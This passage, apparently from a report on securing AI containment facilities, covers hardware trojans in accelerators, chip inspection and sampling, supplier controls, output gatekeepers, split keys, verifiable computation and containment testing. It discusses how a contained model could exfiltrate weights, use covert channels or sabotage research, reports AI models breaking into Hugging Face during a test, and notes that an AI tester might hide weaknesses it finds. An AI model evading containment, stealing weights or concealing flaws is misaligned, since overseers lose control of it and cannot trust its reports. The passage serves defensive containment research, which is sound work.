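
### Comparing chips with their design files

A more direct method is to photograph the inside of a chip and compare the images with the layout. Endres Puschner and colleagues tried this in 2023 on four chips, one each from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations. (Smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips.) Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team could not alter finished chips, so one researcher made 40 small changes to the design files. The others looked for mismatches without knowing what he had changed or where.

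The researchers prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods, took several thousand images with an electron microscope, and used software to check each standard cell. Standard cells are the small ready-made circuits, such as inverters, from which designers assemble most digital logic. The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including all of those at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres, but missed three at 28 nanometres. It raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000.

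The researchers hoped to find the missing three with cleaner rooms and better microscopes. Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images in 2026 and concluded that better images would help but not solve the problem. For each type of cell, they averaged up to 50 examples to remove noise and recorded the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections visible from the back of the chip. They then compared every pair of cells of the same width but with different functions, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical patterns.

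| Generation | Changes missed in 2023 | Average similarity | Pairs of different cells with identical patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0.50 | 5 |

Most of the closest pairs were opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which leaves it unchanged. The improved method found all 40 of the original changes, but it could not detect a swap between cells with identical patterns. The 2023 result therefore overstates how well inspection would work against a skilled attacker, who would choose the swaps that are hardest to see.

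To show what such a swap could do, the researchers altered two cells in a 28-nanometre layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor, without changing any wiring. The altered processor treated every program as fully privileged. The researchers did not manufacture the chip. This trojan had no trigger, so it would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program succeeded in doing something forbidden. A version with a trigger would need many more swaps, which would give inspectors more to find.

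The defence adds unusually little overhead. When the researchers barred nine look-alike cell types from the 28-nanometre design, the chip's area grew by 0.013 percent, and the loss of speed and the increase in power use were each below 0.05 percent. An attacker could still insert the barred cells, but they would no longer resemble any legitimate cell in the design. Only the chip's designer can do this, so the operators of a containment facility would have to ask for it in a contract.

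### Newer generations and larger chips

The leading accelerators are made on 5- and 3-nanometre-class processes, several generations newer than those used for the chips in these images. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. The prediction is plausible but rests on four cell libraries, only one of which shows a marked increase. They also assumed an honest design and an attacker who only swaps standard cells. Doping changes would not show up in these images. Other microscope techniques can reveal them, but using those techniques to get good images of a whole chip would be expensive.

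Chip size is also a problem. At the 2023 false-alarm rate, inspecting an accelerator with 5 billion standard cells would wrongly flag about 1.7 million of them. A person spending one minute on each would need almost 28,000 hours to check them. Software could dismiss many of these false alarms, but the researchers would have to show that it didn't also dismiss a trojan.

The comparison also requires the layout, which an operator who buys accelerators does not have. The chip company could run the inspection and report the result, but the operator would then have to trust the company. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. It found that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most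 harm. Even a perfect match between chip and layout would not reveal a trojan that was already in the design.

### Counterfeits, interception and disputed reports

Counterfeit parts are the most common kind of hardware fraud on the public record. The US Government Accountability Office investigated using a fictitious company. Sellers offered it parts that did not exist, and none of the 16 parts it bought was legitimate. Counterfeiters normally want money, so a relabelled old chip is more likely to fail early than to be used for spying. Counterfeits are a bigger concern for small replacement components than for accelerators bought directly from the maker. But a buyer who cannot detect a crude fake would also miss a careful one made by an intelligence agency.

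States have tampered with equipment in transit. A 2010 internal document from the US National Security Agency, published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, installed implants and sent the packages on. In one case, an implant made contact with the agency several months later. In August 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips to detect smuggling to China, sometimes inside the servers themselves. Anyone who can hide a tracker inside a server has enough access to install something more harmful, such as a backdoor.

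A state can also act as the supplier. In September 2024, pagers and radios belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon and killed dozens of people. Former Israeli agents later said that front companies had sold the devices with explosives already inside. The buyers had used the pagers for months and the radios for years without noticing.

The best-known claim of hardware tampering in data centres remains unproven. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had placed tiny chips on server boards made for the US company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. Supermicro said outside investigators had found no malicious hardware, while Bloomberg stood by its report. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Levine treats the events as unverifiable but the method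 as realistic, which seems fair because adding a component to a board is much easier than altering a processor.

Several claims from 2025 concern equipment that an AI facility would use:

- **AI chips:** In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 accelerator. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence.
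- **Management controllers:** In June, CISA reported that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, controller software that several server makers use. In September, the security company Binarly described ways to get altered firmware past the signature check on Supermicro's controllers. Both findings are well supported, but they concern mistakes, not planted backdoors.
- **Power equipment:** In May, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. The sources were anonymous and did not name the manufacturers. A hidden radio in a data centre's batteries could give a contained model a covert channel if the model could affect the equipment.

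The confirmed cases involve shipping, assembly and fake suppliers. No public case proves that anyone has put a trojan inside a commercial processor during manufacture. This record is a good reason to spend first on securing deliveries, boards and firmware, where attackers have succeeded with ordinary tools. It is weaker evidence that factory trojans don't exist, since a good one would be very hard to find and a state that planted one would have no reason to announce it.

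### The sampling problem

Because the most thorough inspection destroys the chip, operators can apply it only to a sample. If K of N chips are altered and the operators choose n at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When K is small compared with N, this is close to 1 − (1 − n/N)^K.

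Suppose the operators of the hypothetical building take apart 300 of their 10,000 accelerators and the inspection never errs.

| Altered accelerators | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 8 (one server) | 22% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 10,000 (a change to the shared design) | 100% |

Sampling therefore detects widespread changes well but targeted ones poorly. The operators would have to destroy about 3,100 accelerators to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of eight altered ones, and 9,500 to have the same chance of finding a single altered one. Even the sample of 300 would cost $12 million at an assumed price of $40,000 per accelerator, not including the cost of examining them.

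Real inspectors make mistakes. If they recognised an altered chip only half the time, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of catching at least one of 100 would fall from 95 to about 78 percent. But if the trojan consists of cells that look identical to the right ones, inspectors will miss it in every chip, and the 100 percent in the last row becomes zero.

The operators should choose the sample themselves after delivery, so that a dishonest supplier can't send clean chips for inspection. They should also treat later deliveries of spare parts as new batches, because the first sample doesn't cover them. Board-level tampering is easier to detect. X-rays and photographs don't damage a server, so staff can compare every board with a trusted one and find an added component that sampling would probably miss.

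### What the SL5 draft asks of suppliers

The SL5 draft sets requirements for suppliers as well as for the goods they sell. Thiergart and colleagues want contracts to specify an accelerator's security features before the chip company finalises the design, because nobody can add them to a finished chip. The developer must keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, assess them continuously and buy from lists of approved bidders and manufacturers. Suppliers must also pass security terms down to their subcontractors, and the developer must investigate its suppliers' own suppliers and the companies that supply those (fourth- and fifth-party suppliers). People at outside companies who work on critical components need a clearance level, as the developer's own staff do.

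Under the draft, staff must verify the origin of hardware when it arrives, check its settings and look for counterfeits. They inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. If the risk from a critical component is unacceptable, the developer should have a custom version made. The developer should also use several suppliers where the market allows it. For most of these controls, the draft cites existing NIST guidance and adds little detail.

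The acceptance tests for accelerators check only that the promised security features work on a sample of chips. They can expose a broken feature or a false claim in a brochure, but they cannot show that a chip has no hidden functions. The draft does not set the sample size.

Enforcement may be the weakest part. An order for 10,000 accelerators is large for most buyers but small for a company that sells millions, so it gives the buyer little power to audit the factory. The draft calls for chip companies to protect their products against tampering throughout design, manufacture and assembly, but a developer would mostly have to take their word for it. Several developers who set the same conditions together would have a better chance of enforcing them.

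### Trusted factories and domestic production

A government can reduce the risk of factory tampering by vetting the factory. Under the Trusted Foundry programme, the US Department of Defense accredits companies that design, manufacture, package and test chips for it. Thiergart and colleagues think the programme could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working on a government contract. The programme also lacked access to the newest manufacturing processes for much of its history. In 2024, the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to extend protected defence production to leading-edge chips, but this does not help a buyer whose accelerators come from another factory.

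Making ordinary commercial chips domestically is a weaker measure. It makes inspections easier and puts staff under domestic law, but a foreign agency can still recruit an engineer there. It also covers only wafer fabrication. NLnet's *Silicon verification* points out that wafers then cross the globe several times for packaging, testing and assembly. In October 2025, Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Neither a trusted factory nor a domestic one catches a trojan in a licensed design block, because the factory makes whatever the layout contains.

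Both add cost and delay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that tightening the security of an AI chip may mean delaying it or changing its whole supply chain, which goes against commercial incentives. The paper suggests putting security functions on separate hardware instead. A small chip that only checks signatures or limits bandwidth does not need the newest manufacturing process, so a slower and more closely guarded factory could make it.

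### Open and inspectable chips

The security of an open chip depends more on inspection than on trust in the supplier. Anyone can search the public design for backdoors and later compare the finished chip with it. RISC-V is an open instruction set, though people often mistake it for an open chip design. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, points out that a company can build a closed processor that uses RISC-V. OpenTitan, which began in 2018, was the first open-source root of trust in silicon.

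Open designs have since reached modern factories. In May 2026, GlobalPlatform launched Pavona, a collection of open security designs backed by Meta and Qualcomm, among others. The Quantum Insider's *GlobalPlatform Launches Pavona* (2026) reports that Pavona includes two root-of-trust designs that have been through the final design stage for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Even with a public design, a 3-nanometre chip is hard to inspect. The buyer still has to check whether the factory made what the files describe, and the factory's cell library is usually confidential.

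Foresight Institute's *Project Sovereign* describes an effort by two developers, Sudo ML and Quintus Kilbourn, to build open chips. Users would be able to confirm for themselves that a chip runs as intended, without trusting the manufacturer or a cloud provider. The description does not mention a finished chip.

Users can already inspect some of the circuits in the Baochip-1x, another chip with an open design. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a suitable camera can see circuits through the back of an intact chip. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who writes the blog bunnie studios, explains that users can work out from such images the maximum amount of memory a chip could contain. This matters because a hidden block of memory could store malicious code, and a secret sequence of commands could keep it invisible to software. The images show features down to about a thousandth of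 a millimetre, which is far too coarse to reveal a swapped cell or different doping. But the method does not destroy the chip, so users can check every chip for large additions instead of relying on a sample.

Mistakes in open chips are also expensive. Huang described planning a security chip with an open processor core and a proprietary Arm core as a fallback, because nobody would guarantee the open core and a fatal bug could cost $20 million. An open accelerator that could compete with Nvidia's would cost far more, and its billions of cells would be just as hard to inspect. For now, openness is realistic for the small chips that hold keys, check firmware or enforce a bandwidth cap. Accelerators will remain closed, and their operators will have to trust the manufacturer, inspect samples and limit what an altered chip could do.

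## Designing so that no single supplier must be trusted

Inspecting a sample cannot show that every chip in a delivery is clean. Operators can instead assume that some compromised parts will go undetected, and design the system so that one bad supplier cannot break the isolation boundary alone. They might put a simple trusted device in front of a complicated untrusted one, combine parts so that isolation fails only if all of them fail, or have one machine check another's calculations.

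### A gatekeeper at the exit

*Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes TrustGuard, a computer design from Princeton University. TrustGuard relies on a small, separately made device called the Sentry, which sits between the computer and all its external connections. The design treats everything behind the Sentry, including the processor and memory, as possibly malicious. The Sentry releases only output that comes from correctly running software signed by a trusted authority.

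The Sentry cannot run programs by itself. It checks the processor's work in four steps:

1. The processor runs a signed program and sends the Sentry the result of each instruction.
2. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic on its own circuits and compares the results.
3. When data arrive from memory, the Sentry checks a code attached to them, which nobody can forge without the Sentry's secret key. A tree of such codes, whose top value stays inside the Sentry, reveals whether anything has altered the data or replaced them with an older version.
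4. Output waits in a buffer until the Sentry has verified every instruction and piece of data it depends on.

The Sentry can be slower than the processor because it already has the processor's results and can check them in parallel. Suppose a program adds two numbers and then doubles the sum. The processor has to finish the addition before it can double the sum, but the Sentry already has the claimed sum, so it can check both steps at once. If the claimed sum is wrong, the check on the addition fails.

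In simulations, a Sentry running at half the processor's clock speed reduced the processor's performance by an average of 27.9 percent when the link between them carried 8 gigabytes a second, 15.2 percent at 16 gigabytes, and 14.2 percent at 32 gigabytes. The last result is in line with the paper's headline figure of under 15 percent. *TrustGuard*, an earlier dissertation on the design (Ghosh 2017), reported a loss of 8.5 percent with different settings. The 2019 version also used 41 percent more energy than the processor alone.

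The prototype Sentry took 3,543 lines of hardware design code. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 7,270 lines for a simple processor and 15,450 to 22,827 for three faster ones. They argue that the Sentry is simple enough for formal verification and supervised manufacture.

With TrustGuard, a malicious processor can still stop working or signal through the timing of its permitted output. TrustGuard also assumes that the signed software is sound. The prototype handles one processor core and does not support direct memory access, which accelerators need. The processor's maker would have to modify the chip to report its results to the Sentry.

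### What correct execution means for an AI model

The Sentry checks only whether the output follows from the program, the weights and the input. It would therefore not need a specification of the correct answer, which nobody can give for most of the questions people ask a language model. If the operators also fix the random seed and the order of the arithmetic, there is exactly one output the machine should produce.

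A Sentry fast enough for a language model would therefore block a message inserted by a hardware trojan or by malware on the server, but it would release a persuasive lie that the model had computed correctly. Both the Sentry and Guillotine's ban on new machine code would be little use if the signed software included an interpreter for programs the model writes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a variation that suits containment better, in which a small trusted program checks the result of a large untrusted one, and the Sentry checks only the small program. Their examples include software that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, which are much easier to check than to find.

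In a containment facility, the small program could be a proof checker, or a filter that lets out only a yes or no. The model, accelerators and drivers would be on the untrusted side, and a flaw in any of them could not change what the filter permits. This seems the most practical use of a Sentry, but it can enforce only what somebody can write a rule for, such as the length of an essay but not its honesty.

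### Paired encryptors and shared causes

The SL5 draft requires the paired encryptors on links between sites to come from different suppliers and work in series, following a US National Security Agency practice known as the Rule of Two. The inner device encrypts the data, and the outer device encrypts the result. A compromised outer device therefore receives only encrypted data, and if the inner device is compromised, the outer device still encrypts anything it sends. A compromised inner device might still leak information through the size or timing of its messages.

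Suppose each encryptor has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. If the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a cause that affects both devices, such as a tampered chip that both suppliers buy. The chance that both are compromised is then

c + (1 − c) × q²

where c is the 2 percent chance of the shared cause, and q is each device's chance of compromise when the shared cause is absent. To keep each device's total at 5 percent, q must be 0.03 / 0.98, or about 3.1 percent. The result is about 2.1 percent, more than eight times the independent figure.

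| Encryptors in series | All compromised, if independent | All compromised, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several safeguards that people had counted as independent. If two encryptors could fail this way, adding a third hardly helps, because it does nothing about the shared cause. The operators would gain more by finding out what the first two have in common, such as the same encryption library or the same technician installing them.

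Independent suppliers are especially hard to find for advanced chips. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) counted only 13 top-end chip factories, in five countries. They warned that making a chip at two factories and comparing the results gives no assurance if the factories collude.

Supplier diversity can increase the risk if each part can do harm by itself. If devices from two independent suppliers each have a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.75 percent. This is acceptable for encryptors in series, because an eavesdropper has to defeat both. But if operators buy half their accelerators from each of two vendors and load the model weights onto both halves, a thief needs only one compromised vendor to steal them. The NIST guidance behind the SL5 requirement also warns that more varied equipment adds complexity, which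 can lead to configuration mistakes.

### Keys that no single chip holds

Repeating a calculation on several chips can catch errors, but it makes secrets less safe because every chip needs a copy. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built a device called Myst that divides the secret instead. It creates a key as follows:

1. Each chip picks a random secret number and calculates a matching public value.
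2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its public value, so that it cannot change the value later.
3. Once all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their public values and check them against the hashes.
4. The chips add up the public values to get the public key. The private key is the sum of the secret numbers, but no chip ever calculates it.

Suppose three chips randomly pick 4, 9 and 1 from the numbers 0 to 12, then add them, going back to 0 after 12. To someone who knows only the 4 and the 9, all 13 possible totals are equally likely. Real keys use a vastly larger range of numbers. The hashes prevent a compromised chip from waiting to see the other chips' values and then choosing one that produces a key its maker already knows.

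To decrypt or sign something, each chip applies its own secret number, and the device combines the partial results. The key stays secret as long as at least one chip in the group is neither faulty nor compromised. If each chip has probability p of being either, Mavroudis and colleagues give the chance that a group of k chips is secure as 1 − p^k. The formula assumes that faults and compromises are independent across chips, so it has the same weakness as the lower figure for paired encryptors. All the chips also depend on trusted software, and a mistake in shared code could defeat the whole group.

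The prototype had 120 smart-card chips. Using up to ten chips instead of one slowed decryption by less than 1 percent, because the chips work in parallel. Each extra chip added about 90 milliseconds to key creation. Divided into 40 groups of three, the chips performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. If all 1,250 servers in the hypothetical building requested a weight-decryption key at start-up, the prototype could serve them all in about four seconds.

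In the version of Myst that protects secrets best, any one chip can stop its group from working. The designers can require only two chips out of three, which keeps the group running if one fails, but then an attacker who compromises two chips can steal the key. Myst also cannot protect weights after a server has decrypted them. An intruder who controls an authorised server can ask Myst to decrypt or sign things, even though the key never leaves the chips.

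### Chips that prove their results

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers takes 10^12 multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed product, a computer can multiply it by a random column of 10,000 numbers. Separately, it multiplies the second original table by the same column, then the first table by the result. If the product is correct, the two answers match. The check takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer, and a wrong product will almost certainly fail if the random numbers come from a large enough range.

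Wahby and colleagues applied a more general form of this idea to hardware trojans. A fast chip from an advanced, untrusted factory does the calculation and proves each result to a slower chip from an older, trusted one. The fast chip is needed because trusted factories can be far behind the leading edge. The researchers estimated that India's domestic chip technology was 25 years behind and about 100 million times worse on a combined measure of chip area and energy.

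The Zebra system treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The trusted chip sends unpredictable challenges to the untrusted chip and uses the answers to turn a claim about the final layer into a claim about the layer before it. It repeats this until it reaches the input, which it can check directly. For 20 layers of 1 million operations each, direct calculation takes 20 million steps. The work of checking grows with 20 × log₂(1,000,000), or about 400, plus the time to read the input and output. The chance of accepting a wrong result can be less than one in 10^15, however much computing power the untrusted chip has.

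Producing the proof takes far more work than the calculation itself. Zebra beat the trusted chip working alone only when the fast chip was more than a decade ahead in technology and the calculation had tens of thousands of suitable operations, and even then only by about two- or threefold. The trusted chip also needs data prepared in advance, which the operator receives periodically on a hard drive. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, a 2017 follow-up, points out that such comparisons leave out the work of preparing this data.

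AI models consist largely of multiplications and additions, but accelerators round results at each step, while Zebra needs exact arithmetic. Comparisons and operations on individual bits also make Zebra's proofs much larger. An accelerator maker would have to redesign its chips around the proof system, and a buyer of 10,000 chips could not easily demand that.

### Recording traffic and re-running samples

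Operators can check accelerators they already own by repeating some of the work elsewhere. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes this for a treaty between rival states. Neither state trusts the other's chips. One runs a data centre and the other inspects it:

1. Devices called network taps read the traffic entering and leaving the servers and send the inspecting state only hashes of it. The data centre keeps the traffic itself.
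2. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random, and the data centre must supply the matching traffic to a group of isolated computers on its own site.
3. Computers that belong to each state and to a third party run the calculations again.
4. A verdict leaves the site only if all of these computers agree.

The only parts both states must trust are simple optical ones. For example, a splitter made of fused glass fibres copies a light signal without electronics, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. The data centre uses a splitter to see everything the tap sends out, then recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent only the hashes. Cankaya advises against trying to build processors that both sides trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on that problem and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

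The accelerators that repeat the work do not need to be trusted either. A small trusted device gives them the input but not the answer the data centre claimed, so a compromised accelerator cannot just return that answer. The device then compares the results itself. However, if the original and repeating accelerators share a trojan triggered by the input, both will give the same wrong result. The repeated work should therefore run on a different accelerator design, just as diverse double-compiling needs an unrelated compiler.

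Different hardware designs normally round numbers differently, but Cankaya argues that other hardware can reproduce the rounding if the data centre records a few details, including the accelerator type, the software versions and how many requests the accelerators processed together. He demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator he had not optimised for speed.

As with the inspection of sampled accelerators, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false result if 1 percent of the results are false. If only 0.1 percent are false, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. This suits a treaty, because a state that wants to gain much from cheating has to cheat many times, and being caught once is damaging.

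A contained model or a trojan may need only one message to do harm. If one answer in a million is false, checking a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3 percent chance of finding it, and by then the answer will already have left the system. Operators could hold every answer until they had repeated the calculation, but that would roughly double the computing power needed. Sampling is more useful against slow theft of the model's weights, which requires altering outputs over a long period.

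Mathematical proofs could replace the repeated calculations. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, ten accelerators could produce about 1,080 proofs a day. If none failed in a day, one could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.28 percent of the results were false. Proofs for larger models would take longer.

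Most of this work is still at an early stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies it reviews, which include network taps. Cankaya's design also depends on guards and inspectors to make sure the taps are installed correctly and no traffic bypasses them.

### Computing on encrypted data

The chips in Myst jointly use a key that no single chip holds. Other cryptographic methods let machines run whole programs on data they cannot read. One is fully homomorphic encryption, in which a machine adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and only the keyholder can decrypt the result. A trojan in the machine could not read the AI model's weights or recognise a secret trigger value in the data. In 2010, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed running a possibly hostile AI this way, so that nothing it computed would be readable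 until the keyholder decrypted it.

The decrypted answer could still be harmful. Encryption also does not show that the machine did the right calculation, so operators would need a separate proof.

Encrypted computation is also slow. PUMA, a system published in 2023, divides the data among three servers instead of using homomorphic encryption. It took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 400-token answer would take about 33 hours. An ordinary accelerator can produce 30 or more tokens a second with a model of that size, which makes PUMA roughly 10,000 times slower. Its security also depends on no two servers colluding and on all three following the protocol, which a compromised server might not do.

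With a 10,000-fold slowdown, the hypothetical building's 10,000 accelerators would do the work of one. Even if newer methods were 100 times faster than PUMA, they would do the work of only 100. Encrypted computation might suit a small calculation on very sensitive data, but it is not a realistic way to run a frontier model.

### Ten thousand accelerators from one vendor

Suppose one company made all the building's accelerators, and the operators cannot rule out a trojan in the shared design.

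| Design | What it protects | Use in the building |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry | Output, from altered hardware and unsigned software | Can guard the outbound link, but cannot realistically check the accelerators |
| Paired encryptors | Traffic between sites | Work with any number of accelerators, but do not protect the servers |
| Split-key chips | Keys and signatures | Fast enough for all the servers, but do not protect decrypted weights |
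| Verifiable chips | The correctness of suitable calculations | Need redesigned accelerators |
| Sampled re-runs | Results, by detecting frequent errors or tampering | Affordable at this scale, if they run on different hardware |
| Encrypted computation | The secrecy of weights and data | Far too slow |

The Sentry is small because it leaves out the circuits that schedule and predict a processor's work. An accelerator devotes less of its chip to such circuits and much of it to arithmetic, so a device that repeated all the arithmetic would be almost another accelerator. The link between the accelerator and that device would also be a problem, because a single processor core in the simulations already sent its Sentry an average of 9.2 gigabytes a second.

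Guarding the outbound link is much easier. Under a bandwidth cap of 100 kbit/s, a 2-gigahertz processor has 20,000 clock cycles per bit, which is plenty for a simple filter. The operators could put two filtering devices in series, with chips from different factories and filters written by different programmers. They would then need to trust two small devices at the exit instead of 10,000 accelerators, at least for output that a filter can check.

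The gatekeepers would not stop a trojan from falsifying a safety test inside the building, or from letting one program read another's memory. Operators could keep a smaller group of accelerators from a second vendor to repeat important experiments. They should repeat all the tests used to decide whether to release a model, because a sample could miss a single altered result. The second vendor's accelerators would also need the weights, so operators would accept a greater risk of theft for a better chance of detecting sabotage.

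## Testing the containment and judging its cost

The operators of the hypothetical building could install every safeguard described so far and still not know whether the building contains its model. An assessor has to judge that from evidence, and it helps to start with the losses to prevent rather than a list of controls. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) took this approach to planning an AI data centre that could withstand attacks by a state. For the hypothetical building, the losses to prevent are the weights leaving the building, the model attacking outsiders, and the model sabotaging research inside.

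### What the assessor writes down

For each part of the boundary, the assessor records a claim, the evidence for it, who checked the evidence, and what would show the claim is false. The claim has to be specific enough to disprove. "The network is secure" is too vague, so the assessor might instead write "no more than 100 kbit/s leaves the building", which a single transfer above that rate would disprove.

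| Part | Claim | Evidence | Who checks | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound link | At most 100 kbit/s leaves the building, whatever the servers run | Circuit inspection and trial exfiltration | Engineers who did not build the limiter | Data that arrive faster or by another route |
| Isolation layer | The model's programs cannot read or change memory outside their partition | A machine-checked proof and a list of its assumptions | A second proof checker, and reviewers for the assumptions | A false assumption, such as a device that can reach all of memory |
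| Firmware | Every device rejects firmware without a valid signature | Attempts to load altered firmware | The operators, on every device | One device that starts an altered version |
| Installed software | Every file comes from the reviewed source code | Matching builds from independent builders | A builder outside the company | A difference that nobody can explain |
| Accelerator circuits | No chip has a hidden function | Inspection of a sample, and the manufacturer's records | A laboratory independent of the manufacturer | A chip that differs from its layout |
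| Shielding | No usable signal reaches the fence | Measurements at doors, ducts and joints while the servers run | A specialist contractor | One reading that misses the specification |
| Staff | No one person can change the boundary | Attempts with one person's credentials | An outside team | A change that one person approves from two accounts |
| Incoming data | Nothing enters without screening | Harmless marked files sent through every entrance | An outside team | A marked file inside with no screening record |

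The assessor should not average these results, because a model needs only one way out. For this building, the assessor would have to mark the claim about accelerator circuits as "not shown", since sampling misses targeted changes and comparing the circuits with their layout does not reveal a trojan in the design. The assessor would then ask what losses could follow if the claim were false, such as falsified experiments that no filter at the exit would catch.

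### Trial exfiltration and altered firmware

Thiergart and colleagues require exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out, but let the developer decide how often to run them. In the hypothetical building, the testers could start with full control of the servers and use a 1-terabyte file of random numbers as a stand-in for the weights. Random numbers can't be compressed, and losing them does no harm. At the limiter's rate of 100 kbit/s, the testers can move at most 1.08 gigabytes in a day, about 0.1 percent of the file. If they get 2 gigabytes out in a day, either the limiter is faulty or there is another way out.

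The same trial with a 256-bit key would almost certainly succeed. That would show that small secrets can leave, without refuting the claim about the data rate.

The testers should also cut the power to the limiter. A safe device fails closed, meaning that a fault stops all traffic. The SL5 draft assumes that the encryptors between sites will fail closed, and lists how to provide backups for them as an open question.

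The draft's acceptance test for unsigned firmware covers only a sample of accelerators. Each accelerator must reject such firmware even if whoever loads it controls the whole host. The test normally does no damage, so the operators could run it on all 10,000 accelerators, repeat it after every firmware update, and keep sampling for inspections that destroy a chip. They should try a file with no signature, a genuine file with one changed bit, and an old version with a known flaw. The old version has a valid signature, so only rollback protection will stop it.

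### Testing again after every change

A building that passes a security test in January may fail in March because somebody has added a server or changed a permission. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began developing tools that use its own models to test regularly whether its research environments still comply with their security rules. The tests will cover supporting services and configuration as well as individual products, and OpenAI wants to move towards continuous attacks by autonomous agents. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when something accesses them, and automatic probes that check whether the controls work.

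The rules have to cover indirect routes. OpenAI's test containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach a package service that did, and a check for direct connections would have missed this route. A better check treats every service that accepts requests from the model as if the model controlled it, then follows that service's own connections. Software can trace all such routes among 1,250 servers quickly, so the operators could run the check before each change takes effect.

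AI testers make frequent testing affordable, and they attack in much the same way as the contained model would. However, a tester with similar aims to the contained model might not report a weakness it finds. People can confirm any flaw it reports, but a report of no flaws is much weaker evidence that the containment is secure. Operators can measure how well the tester detects flaws by planting harmless ones. If it finds 18 of 20, its true detection rate is probably between about 68 and 99 percent, provided it does not recognise the planted flaws and treat them differently. The tester must also be contained, since the attack on Hugging Face began with models taking a test of hacking skill.

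The assessor should test the staff too, because OpenAI's responders saw warnings weeks before the break-in and let the work continue. The company is now developing tools that can stop evaluations by type of work, agent or task. The assessor could trigger an unannounced alarm and measure how long the servers take to stop.

### Outside audit

The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

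Ordinary security certificates don't fill the gap. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, treats centres that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value and their likely attackers include states and sophisticated insiders. An audit against standards for ordinary business data does not test a centre against those attackers. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) covers security gaps specific to AI data centres, but it is still a draft and offers only basic recommendations.

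An audit can also be sound but leave out an essential part of the system, so anyone who relies on one should read its exclusions before its findings. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service that processes users' data. The review examined the encryption and attestation between parts of the service, and some of the source code. It did not cover the underlying confidential computing platform, which uses AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology that Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacked.

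Auditors also create a risk, because attackers can target them for what they know. RUSI (2026), a British defence institute, produced a matrix for weighing the access that outside evaluators need against the security risks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes to limit what auditors see by recording hashes of a data centre's traffic for later checks, much as in Cankaya's design. It adds a gateway device that removes signals the hashes cannot reveal, such as messages hidden in timing.

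*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes the toughest form of audit. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command would attack strategically important AI systems, using unpublished software flaws, insiders' credentials, break-ins and deception of staff. Nevo argues, probably rightly, that commercial testers cannot replicate the techniques of state agencies. But the agencies would learn every facility's weaknesses, which is a serious drawback for a developer that also fears its own government.

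### What a passed test says about a stronger model

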